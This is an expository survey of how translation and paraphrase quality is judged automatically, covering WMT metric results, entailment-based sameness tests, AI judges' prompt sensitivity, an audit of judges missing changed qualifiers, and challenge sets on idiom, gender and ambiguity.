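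Most scoring programs rank systems much better than individual passages because averaging reduces random errors. Suppose a program's scores differ randomly from human ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and system A is always 5 points better than system B. On one passage, A will score higher about 57% of the time. Over 400 passages, the random error in each system's average shrinks to 1 point, and A will score higher more than 99.9% of the time. A score that is nearly useless for a single text can therefore still help a developer compare systems. But averaging doesn't remove errors that are always in the same direction. If a score barely changes when a system drops a "not", the average over 400 passages will barely reflect those mistakes either.

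The organisers were surprised that chrF and BLEU did so well, since trained metrics had beaten them in recent years. Lavie and colleagues suggest possible causes but say the result needs more analysis. The organisers had chosen difficult texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages, and some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on metrics like COMET. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out, COMET's accuracy at ranking systems rose from 71% to 77%, still slightly behind chrF.

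Simple scores also rely heavily on the reference translation. In language pairs with poor references, chrF's accuracy at ranking systems was 15 percentage points lower than in pairs with good ones. GPT-4.1's was only 3 points lower, and several smaller AI judges did better in the pairs with poor references. Simple scores are therefore a reasonable choice for a laboratory with professional reference translations, but a pharmacist who has only an English leaflet and a French one can't use them.

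Lavie and colleagues also tested whether programs could catch disastrous translations, those that people scored below 10 out of 100. These were common in some languages because translation systems had produced the wrong language, dialect or script. The organisers measured success with F1 and gave each program the threshold that suited it best in hindsight. For Serbian, where some systems had used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, a second human annotator reached 86%, the best program 74% and BLEU only 18%. For Russian, the best programs reached 16%, and the second annotator reached only 13% because people largely disagreed about which translations were disastrous.

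### Finding the error

A checker must locate errors to explain its verdict. In 2025 the organisers asked programs to mark the faulty characters and the severity of each error. They computed F1 over characters, with half credit for the right place but the wrong severity. Averaged over the 16 language pairs, the three main entries scored 9.1%, 11.6% and 13.5%. xCOMET, an older trained metric that also marks errors, scored 12.6%.

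Lavie and colleagues give 47.5% for a second human annotator in the 14 language pairs that had one, and Almaghout and colleagues repeat the comparison as 47% against 9–13% for programs. However, the 14 separate scores that Lavie and colleagues list for the second annotator average only 40%. Much of that average comes from Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, where many translations were wrong from beginning to end and two people easily marked the same text. In the other ten pairs, the second annotator averaged 27% and the best program about 11%. For English to Japanese, the scores were 12% and 10%. People were still clearly better than programs in 2025, but by a smaller margin than the usual figures suggest, and they agreed poorly with each other.

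In at least one language pair, more recent AI methods agree with experts on translation errors about as well as experts agree with each other. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), three professional linguists independently marked the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations under the RATE scheme. One expert's marks matched another's with an F1 of 45.5%. GPT-5.4 with a detailed prompt reached 48.7%, and a combination of three AI models reached 52.1% at about a twentieth of the cost of the experts. The combination also found 82% of the severe errors, against 65% for an expert. It was worse than the experts at choosing the better of two translations overall, scoring 69% against their 75%.

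These figures can't be compared directly with the 13.5% from 2025, because Popov and colleagues used a more careful answer key and a different rule for matching marks. The same xCOMET scored 11.5% on English to Russian in 2025 and 24.3% in their test, so the change of test alone roughly doubled its result. Annotators from the ordinary WMT campaign reached only 20.6% against the same experts. Their marks were usually right (62% precision), but they found just 12% of what the experts found.

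Almaghout and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in the same month, though with less capable models. On their MQM data, people generally agreed with one another better than with the models, and Almaghout and colleagues considered both unreliable in most settings. When they asked the models for the position of each error in the text, at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words the model had quoted, so they had to search the text for those words instead. Searching doesn't always work either, because a faulty "a" or "in" may occur several times in a passage. Juraska and colleagues found that 21% of the errors marked in one set of English to German translations consisted of text that appeared more than once.

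### Certifying one text

In 2026, WMT made judging individual texts a separate task. WMT26 describes the aim as identifying passages that people can publish or use without further human intervention. A program must answer yes or no for each passage, without a reference translation. A passage counts as error-free if human annotators scored it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors.

The organisers sensibly ask for both conditions. Their rule for converting marked errors into a score subtracts 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. The leaflet without "not" therefore scores 90, the same as a leaflet with four clumsy phrases, and passes the threshold of 85. Only the marked error keeps it from counting as error-free. Because a deleted word leaves no characters to highlight, the 2026 rules for locating errors include a separate field for omissions.

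The organisers measure success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Count the sound passages that a checker approves (TP) and rejects (FN), and the faulty ones that it approves (FP) and rejects (TN). Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 translated passages are sound, and a checker gives the right answer on 80% of both the sound and the faulty ones. It approves 720 sound passages and 20 faulty ones, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.41. A program that approved everything would be right 90% of the time, but its MCC is set at 0 because its answers don't distinguish sound passages from faulty ones.

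WMT26 warns entrants that the threshold of 85 depends on how the annotators worked and that they shouldn't apply it to scores from elsewhere without checking. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026), who were entrants, prompted GPT-5.4 to score each passage without listing errors, then used data from earlier years to look for a threshold between good and bad translations. Two setups could separate good from bad equally well overall and still differ in how much a small change of threshold hurt them. Because they expected the 2026 annotators to judge differently, they chose a setup that gave decent results over a wide range of thresholds instead of one that gave better results over a narrow range. They concede that they were extrapolating, since they had tested on only two language pairs with real annotations. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they made faulty examples by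 inserting and deleting random words.

Another entry used no threshold. *FACET*, described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), has a model search each passage for fluency and accuracy errors and each document for inconsistencies, then labels a passage error-free if no errors remain after it merges the lists. A person can inspect the errors behind every rejection, but an approval gives them nothing to inspect and is only as reliable as the search.

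Other changes in 2026 affect what the results can show. Annotators now judge several translations of the same text at once. When programs are scored on locating errors, a minor error counts a quarter as much as a major one. People no longer write the reference translations from scratch; they are corrected machine translations or program output (WMT26), which could make overlap scores favour machine phrasing. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 errors marked in the human evaluation across 48 systems, 49.1% of them major. The category field is empty for every error, so the data don't show whether an annotator objected to the meaning or the style. Severity is only a partial substitute, since confusing wording also counts as major.

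The title of the WMT26 findings paper, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, includes the phrase "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". That is good news for a regulator or small developer who wants to run a checker without depending on a large AI company. But a model that is competitive with other programs may still not be safe to rely on for a single leaflet.

The reliability of an approval also depends on how often the translation system makes errors. In the example above, 20 of the 740 approved passages (2.7%) were faulty. If 400 of the 1,000 passages had been faulty, the same checker would have approved 80 of them along with 480 sound ones, so one approved passage in seven would have contained an error. A checker's approvals could therefore be much less reliable for leaflets in Northern Sámi than for English to German news, even if it were equally accurate on both, because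 the translations themselves would be worse.

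## How do entailment tests and AI judges reach a verdict?

Similarity and translation scores measure how close two texts are, but a developer must decide how close is close enough. An entailment test is more definite because it checks whether one text must be true if the other is. In principle, it can distinguish the leaflet without "not" from the harmless rewording, however many words each shares with the source. AI judges are more flexible because a developer can describe in ordinary language which changes matter.

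### Three labels

An entailment classifier is a model trained to compare two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assign a probability to each of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" means the premise rules it out, and "neutral" means neither. A developer usually takes the most probable label as the verdict.

In practice, the meaning of the labels depends on the people who wrote the training examples. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 sentence pairs for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, far more than anyone had before. About 2,500 online workers read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote a new one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions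 gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (definitely true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (might be true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (definitely false).

The third example counts as a contradiction only because both captions describe the same moment. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" could both be true if they were about different boats. Bowman and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by tying both sentences to one scene. This approach also suits a check on rewriting, since the source and the output should be about the same thing.

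The workers could also use what they knew about the world, so the labels record what a sensible reader would conclude rather than what strictly follows, and sensible readers sometimes disagree. When Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs, at least three agreed on 98% of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. One pair was "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

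The photo captions in this collection have little in common with leaflets. They are descriptions in the present tense, which *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) calls a substantial limitation for contracts, with their many modal verbs ("may", "must" and the like). MultiNLI, a later collection of 433,000 pairs described in *Multi-Scales Data Augmentation Approach In Natural Language Inference For Artifacts Mitigation* (2022), covers several genres, but mistakes about things that have not happened persist. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), a classifier given "The man anticipated cold weather on his trip" assigned high entailment probabilities to statements that treated the cold weather as having arrived. It also confused having homework to do with doing it, and sometimes scored hypotheses higher for sharing words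 with the premise even when they made no sense. A classifier that mistakes expected events for actual ones could easily judge that "the drug may reduce pain" entails "the drug reduces pain".

### Two-way entailment as a definition of sameness

To test whether two texts mean the same, a program runs the classifier twice and swaps the texts for the second run. It counts them as the same only if both runs return entailment. A careful reader who applied this test to the leaflet would reach roughly these verdicts:

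| Output | Source entails output? | Output entails source? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hedge dropped | No, neutral | Yes | No |
| Negation dropped | No, contradiction | No, contradiction | No |
| Dose advice left out | Yes | No, neutral | No |
| French | Doubtful, since "ne doivent pas" is firmer than "should not" | Yes, near enough | Doubtful |

The leaflet without the hedge is labeled "neutral" rather than "contradiction" because a drug that may reduce pain might in fact reduce it. A program that checked only for contradictions would therefore approve this version.

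Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the two-way test to find questions on which a language model is guessing. Their method has three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in how it picks words.
2. Sort the answers into groups. An answer joins a group if it and the group's first member entail each other in the context of the question.
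3. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how scattered the answers are: −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of answers in group c.

If all ten answers mean "Paris", the entropy is 0, even if they are all worded differently. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30. This is the simpler of two versions; the other weights each answer by its probability. Grouping by meaning matters because a small difference in wording can make an answer wrong. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered G12D.

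Semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones fairly well. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, it was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy calculated from the wording alone. But a mistake in grouping one answer out of ten does limited harm here, whereas someone certifying a leaflet has only one output to judge.

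The strict test also separates answers that most people would treat as the same. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a broadcaster had launched its digital service, and their program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, because the date entails the year but not the reverse. This made the model look uncertain when it wasn't. For longer texts, where they used a classifier that missed some entailments, they relaxed the rule so that two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. The relaxed rule would group the year with the date, and it would also group the leaflet with its hedge-free version.

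Comparing each answer only with the first member of a group assumes that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Classifiers tolerate small differences, so they may accept "may reduce" as equivalent to "can reduce", and "can reduce" as equivalent to "reduces", but still reject "may reduce" as equivalent to "reduces".

The choice of method seems to matter little for sorting short answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a person's groupings with those of an embedding method, a classifier and a language model that judged entailment. All the methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement with the person, and none was consistently ahead.

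People often accept two sentences as paraphrases when entailment doesn't hold in both directions. In *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level*, annotators found two-way entailment in only 64% of the sentence pairs they had labelled as paraphrases. Another 28% had entailment in one direction and 8% in neither. In one pair from the last group, one sentence had "getting" something and the other had "having a higher chance of getting" it, yet 80% of the annotators accepted the pair as a paraphrase. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" is a similar edit, so many people would probably accept it too.

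### What the definition leaves out

Two texts can entail each other and still affect readers differently. Replacing "reduce" with "ease", for example, can change a sentence's tone without changing whether it is true. Differences in implication are more troublesome. A strictly logical test would treat "some adults" and "some adults, possibly all" as equivalent, although only the first hints that the drug fails in other adults. Human labellers who go by ordinary understanding might well judge the two phrases different, and a classifier trained on their labels could give either verdict.

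The advice about tablets is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so the definition doesn't strictly apply to it. Questions have the same problem. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) defines paraphrase as two-way logical entailment given some shared background knowledge. It turns questions into statements by putting a fixed placeholder where the unknown answer would go, so "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" becomes "x wrote *Hamlet*". Two questions are paraphrases if the resulting statements entail each other.

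A similar conversion would work for the dose limit. "Patients should not take more than four tablets a day" could become "A patient who follows this leaflet takes at most four tablets a day". If the "not" is missing, the converted statement describes a patient who takes more than four, so the test finds the contradiction. But "must not" converts to the same statement as "should not", so the conversion loses the difference between a ban and advice, which is the doubtful point in the French leaflet. Most developers don't convert anything. A classifier returns a label for any two strings of text, so the user gets no warning that the labels were meant for statements.

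### Checking by question and answer

Some programs generate questions from the output, answer each one from both texts and compare the answers. If the output drops the "not" from a leaflet's warning against taking more than four tablets, the answer to "How many tablets may a patient take?" would be "at most four" from the source and "more than four" from the output. This check can show which fact changed, which a single label doesn't.

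A question-based check misses any change in meaning that its questions don't cover. "What does the drug reduce?" has the answer "pain" whether the text says the drug reduces pain or may reduce it. Farquhar and colleagues, who generate questions to check the claims in biographies, found that this step was their main source of errors, because the questions sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim. They also told the model to avoid yes-or-no questions and to keep the answers as short as possible, such as a name, place or thing. Those instructions suit biographies, but they would not produce a question whose answer is "may".

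A check of this kind did badly on legal sentences. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the scores of a program called QuestEval and people's ratings of whether the legal meaning had survived. The correlation rose to 0.68 when artificial pairs were added, perhaps because such pairs are easier to judge. The paper's own model, also called JUDGEBERT, was trained on ratings of this kind and reached 0.74 without the added pairs.

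### What an AI judge is asked

The meaning of an AI judge's verdict depends mostly on the prompt, which may contain a rubric (a description of what to look for), an answer scale and a description of the points on it. The developer then sets a threshold, and outputs that score above it pass.

Small changes to an AI judge's prompt can change the standard it applies. To decide whether a model had answered a question correctly, Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the answer meant the same as the expected one "within the context of the question". With that wording, the judge may accept "1998" when the expected answer is "1 October 1998", although their two-way entailment test treated the two as different in meaning. If a prompt instead says that a good summary contains only statements that the source entails, the judge applies a one-way entailment test.

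The threshold for an acceptable rewrite can also depend on its purpose. In *German4All* (Anschütz, Pham and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 rewrote some 26,000 paragraphs of German Wikipedia at five reading levels, from easy language for people with reading difficulties to academic prose. A second model, Gemma 3, judged whether each version reflected the content incorrectly, approximately or correctly, and how often it dropped or added information, from "never" to "often". The researchers discarded paragraphs with an "incorrect" version but accepted "approximately". Frequent omissions counted against a paragraph only at the academic level, since an easy version ought to leave out details. These and a few other criteria removed 814 paragraphs.

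The judge was harsher than people about information lost at the easier levels, but the human ratings were not a reliable standard either. Sixteen German speakers answered the same questions about a sample of 75 rewrites, and their agreement on whether the content was preserved averaged only 0.31 on Krippendorff's alpha.

Prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can produce different verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of a prompt that asks how far one text conveys the same information as another, on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When they ran one prompt repeatedly, agreement was 0.89 across their models. Across the five wordings, it was 0.54 for GPT-4o, 0.51 for Kimi K2.5, 0.36 for Llama 3.3, 0.32 for GPT-oss-120B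 and 0.23 for Qwen3-VL. Human annotators given reworded instructions, on a mixture of tasks, reached 0.80.

Some of these differences, which Subasic and colleagues treat as instability, may be reasonable responses to the wording. The first version of the prompt describes only the two ends of the scale. The second describes a 4 as "Most information conveyed, minor differences", which fits the hedge-free leaflet, so a developer who set the threshold at 4 would approve it. The researchers did check that their versions were equivalent, but they relied partly on an embedding model and on AI judges, the kind of system the prompts were written for. Annotators rated pairs of prompts at 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task, AI judges gave similarity ratings of 79% to 84%, and the embedding model gave 0.93.

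Giving the judge all five wordings of the prompt and keeping only scores that more than half of them shared raised the correlation with human scores on this task's data to 0.63, from 0.42 with the original prompt alone. However, on tasks with a numerical scale, about 41% of texts never got such a majority, so the method gave no verdict on them.

### One changed qualifier in eighty passages

Kaliutau ran an audit on 24 and 25 November 2026 to test whether AI judges notice a change of commitment, and whether they still notice it when the surrounding text also changes. He took 80 short English passages from a public data set of texts by language models and planted one change in each. Forty of the changes affected a modal verb or similar word, 29 affected a word for frequency or quantity ("some streams" became "all streams", for example), and 11 affected a degree of precision.

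Each judge then assessed the changed passage in three conditions:

- **Bare.** The planted change was the only difference from the source.
- **Rewrite.** Gemma 4 31B reworded every other sentence but copied the sentence with the planted change word for word.
- **Checklist.** The text was the same as in the rewrite, but the prompt told the judge what to check.

The basic prompt had the judge decide whether each candidate "preserves the meaning of SOURCE" without specifying what that covered. The checklist listed factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility versus necessity, frequency, scope and cause. Under it, the judge was to reject any candidate that changed the certainty, even if the gist was the same. Every prompt also included two controls in random order: a copy that differed only in a heading, which the judge should approve, and a denial of the source, which it should reject.

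Every planted change altered the meaning, so every approval was false. The last two columns give the difference in percentage points, counting only passages where the judge gave a usable answer in both conditions.

| Judge | False approvals, bare | False approvals, rewrite | False approvals, checklist | Rise from rewriting | Fall from checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
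| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

No judge that approved a change on its own rejected the same change in a rewrite. Similarly, the checklist never led a judge to approve a rewrite that the judge had rejected without it.

A changed word is easier to miss when everything around it has changed as well. This probably explains some of the failures, but it can't explain all of them. In one case, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this change when it was the only one. It approved a full rewrite containing the same change, giving a reason that mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but rejected that rewrite once it had the checklist. The reasons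 for 26 of the 166 false approvals in rewrites contained both the original word and its replacement. Kaliutau warns that this is only a way to find examples worth reading, but it suggests that some judges noticed the change and applied a loose standard. They seem to have compared the overall message when judging a paraphrase. The checklist helps with both problems because it directs the judge to the right words and states that a change in them counts.

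Some of the 960 planned calls failed, leaving 924 usable answers. Only three of the eight comparisons met the standards for completeness and controls that Kaliutau had set beforehand. Four of the other five fell short only because too many answers were missing. In the fifth, too many answers were missing and GLM approved just under 90% of the copies that differed by a heading. The missing answers could not reverse the main result, since every effect would keep its direction even if all of them had gone against it.

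The results have other limits. One annotator chose the changes, and the force of at least one, a new "always", was unclear because the next sentence gave an exception to it. Gemma did all the rewriting and was also one of the judges, so it may have favored its own prose. That can't fully explain its leniency, though, because it was also by far the most lenient judge of bare changes. A review of 24 rewrites found that 20 might contain a further change of meaning besides the planted one. This makes the approvals in the rewrite condition look worse, but a judge with the checklist may also have rejected some passages because of the further change rather than the planted one.

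The audit's most serious gap is that it includes no sound paraphrases. The copy with a new heading is nearly identical to the source, so approving it proves little. A judge that rejected every substantial rewording would have scored perfectly in both the rewrite and the checklist conditions, but it would be useless to an editor. The checklist could make judges reject sound paraphrases because it tells them to reject any added or dropped proposition, and even a good paraphrase shifts a few details. Until somebody measures false rejections, the fall of 24 to 76 points shows that the checklist makes judges stricter but is only partial evidence that it makes them better. Because the changes were planted, the audit also can't measure how often AI editors drop qualifiers on their own.

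### Sound rewrites of long documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (ACL 2026), tested whether the metrics' scores changed when summaries were altered in ways that should not affect the scores. The summaries were of science-fiction stories, human-rights judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o altered each one in seven ways, such as paraphrasing it, simplifying it or replacing words with synonyms.

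The researchers tested six programs that score whether a source supports a summary. Two, called SummaC, apply entailment classifiers to pairs of sentences, and the others are models trained for this or related tasks. Since most can't read a long document at once, the researchers scored each summary sentence separately. They used embeddings to find the most similar sentences in the source, compared the summary sentence with each of these and its neighbours, and kept the best score. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

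For the legal summaries, where scores were least stable, the averages were as follows (0 is worst and 1 is best).

| Program | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Source sentence added | "Negated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
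| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the average legal summary would pass AlignScore as written but fail after being paraphrased. Paraphrasing barely changed MiniCheck and UniEval scores. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised most scores, presumably because the source fully supports a copied sentence, which raises the average.

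The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-4o was supposed to introduce negations that left the meaning alone, as in "not inexpensive" for "expensive", and Mujahid and colleagues conclude that even the two steadiest programs handle logically equivalent negation poorly. But in the example they print, a statement that certain programs learn from observations has become a statement that they do not. An entailment classifier they ran as a check labelled 54% to 68% of the sentences in these versions as contradicting the original, against at most about 5% for any other kind of change. They attribute this to negations that cancel out over a whole summary, and acknowledge that nobody checked by hand. It seems at least as likely that many of the versions were false. In that case the scores from MiniCheck and UniEval were right to fall by half, and the worrying results are the scores that hardly changed,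 such as AlignScore's on the science-fiction summaries, which rose slightly from 0.18 to 0.20.

The classifier check could also miss changes in meaning, because it counted only contradictions. It would have labeled a paraphrase that turned "may" into "will" as neutral and passed it as faithful.

Long texts cause problems for all the programs. Averaging sentence scores hides isolated errors. If one reversed sentence scores 0 and the rest score 1, a 12-sentence summary still averages 0.92 and a 43-sentence one 0.98. Taking the lowest sentence score would avoid this, but it would fail a summary for one clumsy sentence. Scores also depend on how much context the program is given. AlignScore gave the original legal summaries 0.36 when it used single source sentences and 0.64 when it also used two neighbours on each side. In the legal texts, sentences that overlapped with many parts of the source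 scored lower, probably because the evidence for a general statement is scattered over pages and no single passage entails it.

### Do judges and embeddings agree?

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool that makes small changes to text, usually without altering its meaning. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the texts in each of 313 pairs still meant the same thing. Its verdicts correlated moderately with embedding similarity (a rank correlation of 0.57) and more weakly with the number of characters changed (−0.37). These figures are rough because the pairs came from only six source texts. The judge also wrongly accepted as equivalent a version of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France".

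AI judges and embedding scores disagree when similarity in wording doesn't match similarity in meaning. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) lists the cases where the two differed most in rating how closely a guessed topic matched the true one, each on a scale with a maximum of 5.

| Guess | True topic | AI judge | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Oracle of Delphi | 5 | 2.73 |
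| Statistics | Confusion of correlation and causation | 4 | 1.63 |
| Halo | Halo effect in marketing | 1 | 3.54 |
| Mass gatherings | Mass | 1 | 3.03 |

Shared words raised the embedding score, while the judge identified the Pythia as the oracle at Delphi. These examples are the most extreme, and on average the two methods gave similar results. But in legal text, a single word can matter as much as it does in a dose limit, and *JUDGEBERT* found that one widely used kind of sentence embedding had a correlation of only 0.13 with people's ratings of legal meaning.

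When a judge and an embedding score disagree, a developer has good reason to have a person check the text. Agreement is less informative, because both can be wrong about the same text. A rewrite that follows its source closely but changes "often" to "always" will normally have a high embedding score, and the four judges in Kaliutau's audit approved more than half of such rewrites when they had no checklist.

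## Where do translators and automatic measures disagree?

When an embedding score and an AI judge disagree about a translation, the obvious remedy is to ask a translator. But translators disagree too, and often about different texts from the ones that trouble the programs. Eight cases show where the verdicts part:

- **Idiom.** The German "Ich verstand nur Bahnhof", literally "I only understood train station", becomes "It was all Greek to me".
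- **Cultural substitution.** Paul's "holy kiss" becomes "a hearty handshake".
- **Familiar "you".** "I am glad that you agree" goes into French with the familiar "tu" instead of the polite "vous".
- **Forced gender.** "The manager fired the baker" goes into French, where the baker has to be "le boulanger" or "la boulangère".
- **Ambiguity resolved.** "Since we were elected" becomes "from the time we were elected", though "since" could also mean "because".
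- **Advertisement.** An invented slogan, "The raincoat that laughs at Manchester", becomes "The raincoat that laughs at Bergen" for customers in Norway.
- **Lost negation.** The drug leaflet loses the "not" from its dose limit.
- **Lost hedge.** "This freedom could end" becomes "this freedom will end".

In the table, answers marked "measured" are based on an experiment. The others are inferred from each theory's criteria or from how the program works, except for the handshake, which Nida discussed.

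| Case | Formal equivalence | Dynamic equivalence | Purpose-based view | Similarity or quality score | Two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | Keep the image, add a note | Accept | Accept, except in a language lesson | Lower if the wording departs from the reference (measured) | Pass if read figuratively |
| Cultural substitution | Reject | Accept | Depends on the reader | Middling | Fail both ways |
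| Familiar "you" | Accept either form | Accept between friends | Follow the client's wishes | Lower (measured) | Pass |
| Forced gender | Accept with a note | Accept what the context suggests | Depends on the use | Often misses a wrong gender (measured) | Fail one way |
| Ambiguity resolved | Reject | Accept if the first readers were in no doubt | Accept in instructions, reject in a treaty | Often the same choice whatever the source means (measured) | Fail one way |
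| Advertisement | Reject | Accept | Accept | Lower | Fail both ways |
| Lost negation | Reject | Reject | Reject | High for word overlap; trained scores often notice reversed meaning (measured) | Fail both ways |
| Lost hedge | Reject | Reject | Reject in a leaflet | Barely changes | Fail one way |

Much of the measured evidence comes from challenge sets, which are collections of translations with planted errors. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, assembled 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each has a source, a reference, a good translation and a worse one containing a particular error. A scoring program succeeds on an example if it gives the good translation the higher score, and its result is

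τ = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures),

with ties counted as failures. A τ of 0 means that the program was right half the time, and a τ of 0.6 means 80%. In a second *ACES* paper (2023), the same researchers reported results for 33 programs. Success means only that the program put two translations in the right order, and the bad one might still clear a developer's threshold.

### Changes made for the reader

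Amrhein and colleagues count the literal "I only understood train station" as the error and "it was all Greek to me" as the good translation, so on idioms they agree with dynamic equivalence. The challenge sets also measure how strongly some scores favour the reference's wording. One system translated "dragon flies" as "Drachenfliegen", which is German for hang-gliding. The researchers wrote two corrections, one with the reference's word, "Libellen", and one with a synonym, "Wasserjungfern". Across examples of this kind, scores that use a reference ranked the correction above the error 11 percentage points less often when the correction contained the synonym. For scores without a reference, the choice of word made no difference.

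Translators don't always accept one idiom as a replacement for another. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected the Last Translation Benchmark, 3,456 examples that most leading systems translate badly. The contributor of each example also wrote rules for what a good translation must do. One Greek text describes a power cut, a missed deadline and furious clients, then ends with an idiom that literally tells someone called Charalambos to cry. Gemma 4 translated the idiom as "Cry me a river". This fails under the contributor's rule because the English phrase dismisses the sufferer, while the Greek only expresses disaster. The contributor wrote "It was a complete disaster" instead.

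The handshake fails the two-way test because a Roman who shook hands would not have done what Paul asked, and some of Nida's critics would object for the same reason. But adapting a text to another culture doesn't always change what it asks or asserts. In a Korean dialogue from the benchmark, an apple seller calls an elderly customer "halmeoni" (grandmother), an ordinary way to address an old stranger. Most systems wrote "Grandma", which in English makes the customer a relative. The rule allows "ma'am" or no form of address. Amrhein and colleagues similarly treat converting "100 feet" to "30.5 metres" as good and to "100 metres" as an error, although the error keeps the original number. In both examples, the more accurate version is further from the source's wording.

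*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) compares models' translations of the same sentences with and without an instruction about audience and tone. For a sarcastic message between two friends, the uninstructed French version was "Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord", which is stiff and uses the polite "vous". The instructed version was "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement", which uses the informal "tu". Across five languages, instructions lowered the average xCOMET score by 0.014 to 0.049 on its scale of 0 to 1, and a character-overlap score by 3.7 to 11.1 points out of 100, partly because some of the reference translations were rather formal.

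Trained metrics have had little chance to learn about tone from human ratings. When Almaghout and colleagues compared annotators, the F1 between them for register errors was 0.00. The word "finalement", however, means something like "in the end" and adds a suggestion that the friend took some persuading, which isn't in the English sentence. The translation would pass the two-way test if "tu" were the only difference, but it shouldn't pass with "finalement" in it.

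The raincoat slogan is the strongest case for judging a translation by its purpose. The slogan depends on readers knowing that the city is rainy, and Norwegians know that about Bergen. But replacing one name with another is also among the errors that Amrhein and colleagues deliberately insert, as when "Garza" replaces Madonna in a list of musical influences. A program that reliably caught that error would also reject the change to Bergen. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the client wanted, and that information is not in the source or the translation.

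### Choices the source leaves open

A French translation of "The manager fired the baker" that uses "la boulangère" entails the English sentence, but the English doesn't entail that the baker was a woman. Every possible French translation of the sentence therefore fails a strict two-way entailment test, unless the reader takes the masculine form as neutral.

Translation systems sometimes get gender wrong even when the context supplies it. In an example from Zouhar and colleagues, Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" in "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" with a Czech word for female nurses.

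Automatic scores often miss such mistakes. In the *ACES* version of this test, the German source has "die Bäckerin", a female baker, and the English reference has only "the baker". The program has to choose between "the female baker" and "the male baker". COMET is given the source as well as the reference, so it had the information it needed. It was right for 80% of women and 72% of men whose jobs fitted gender stereotypes, but for only 37% of women and 27% of men whose jobs went against them. Programs that were not given a reference generally did better, and one version of MetricX was right at least 93% of the time in all four groups.

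The English word "since" can mean "because" or "from the time". Amrhein and colleagues took French and German sources that make the meaning clear and paired them with English reference translations that leave it ambiguous. A version of MetricX that uses the reference scored the "from the time" translation higher in all 212 examples, including the 106 where the source meant "because". CometKiwi, which uses no reference, scored the correct translation higher in all the examples about time but in only 57 of the 106 about causes.

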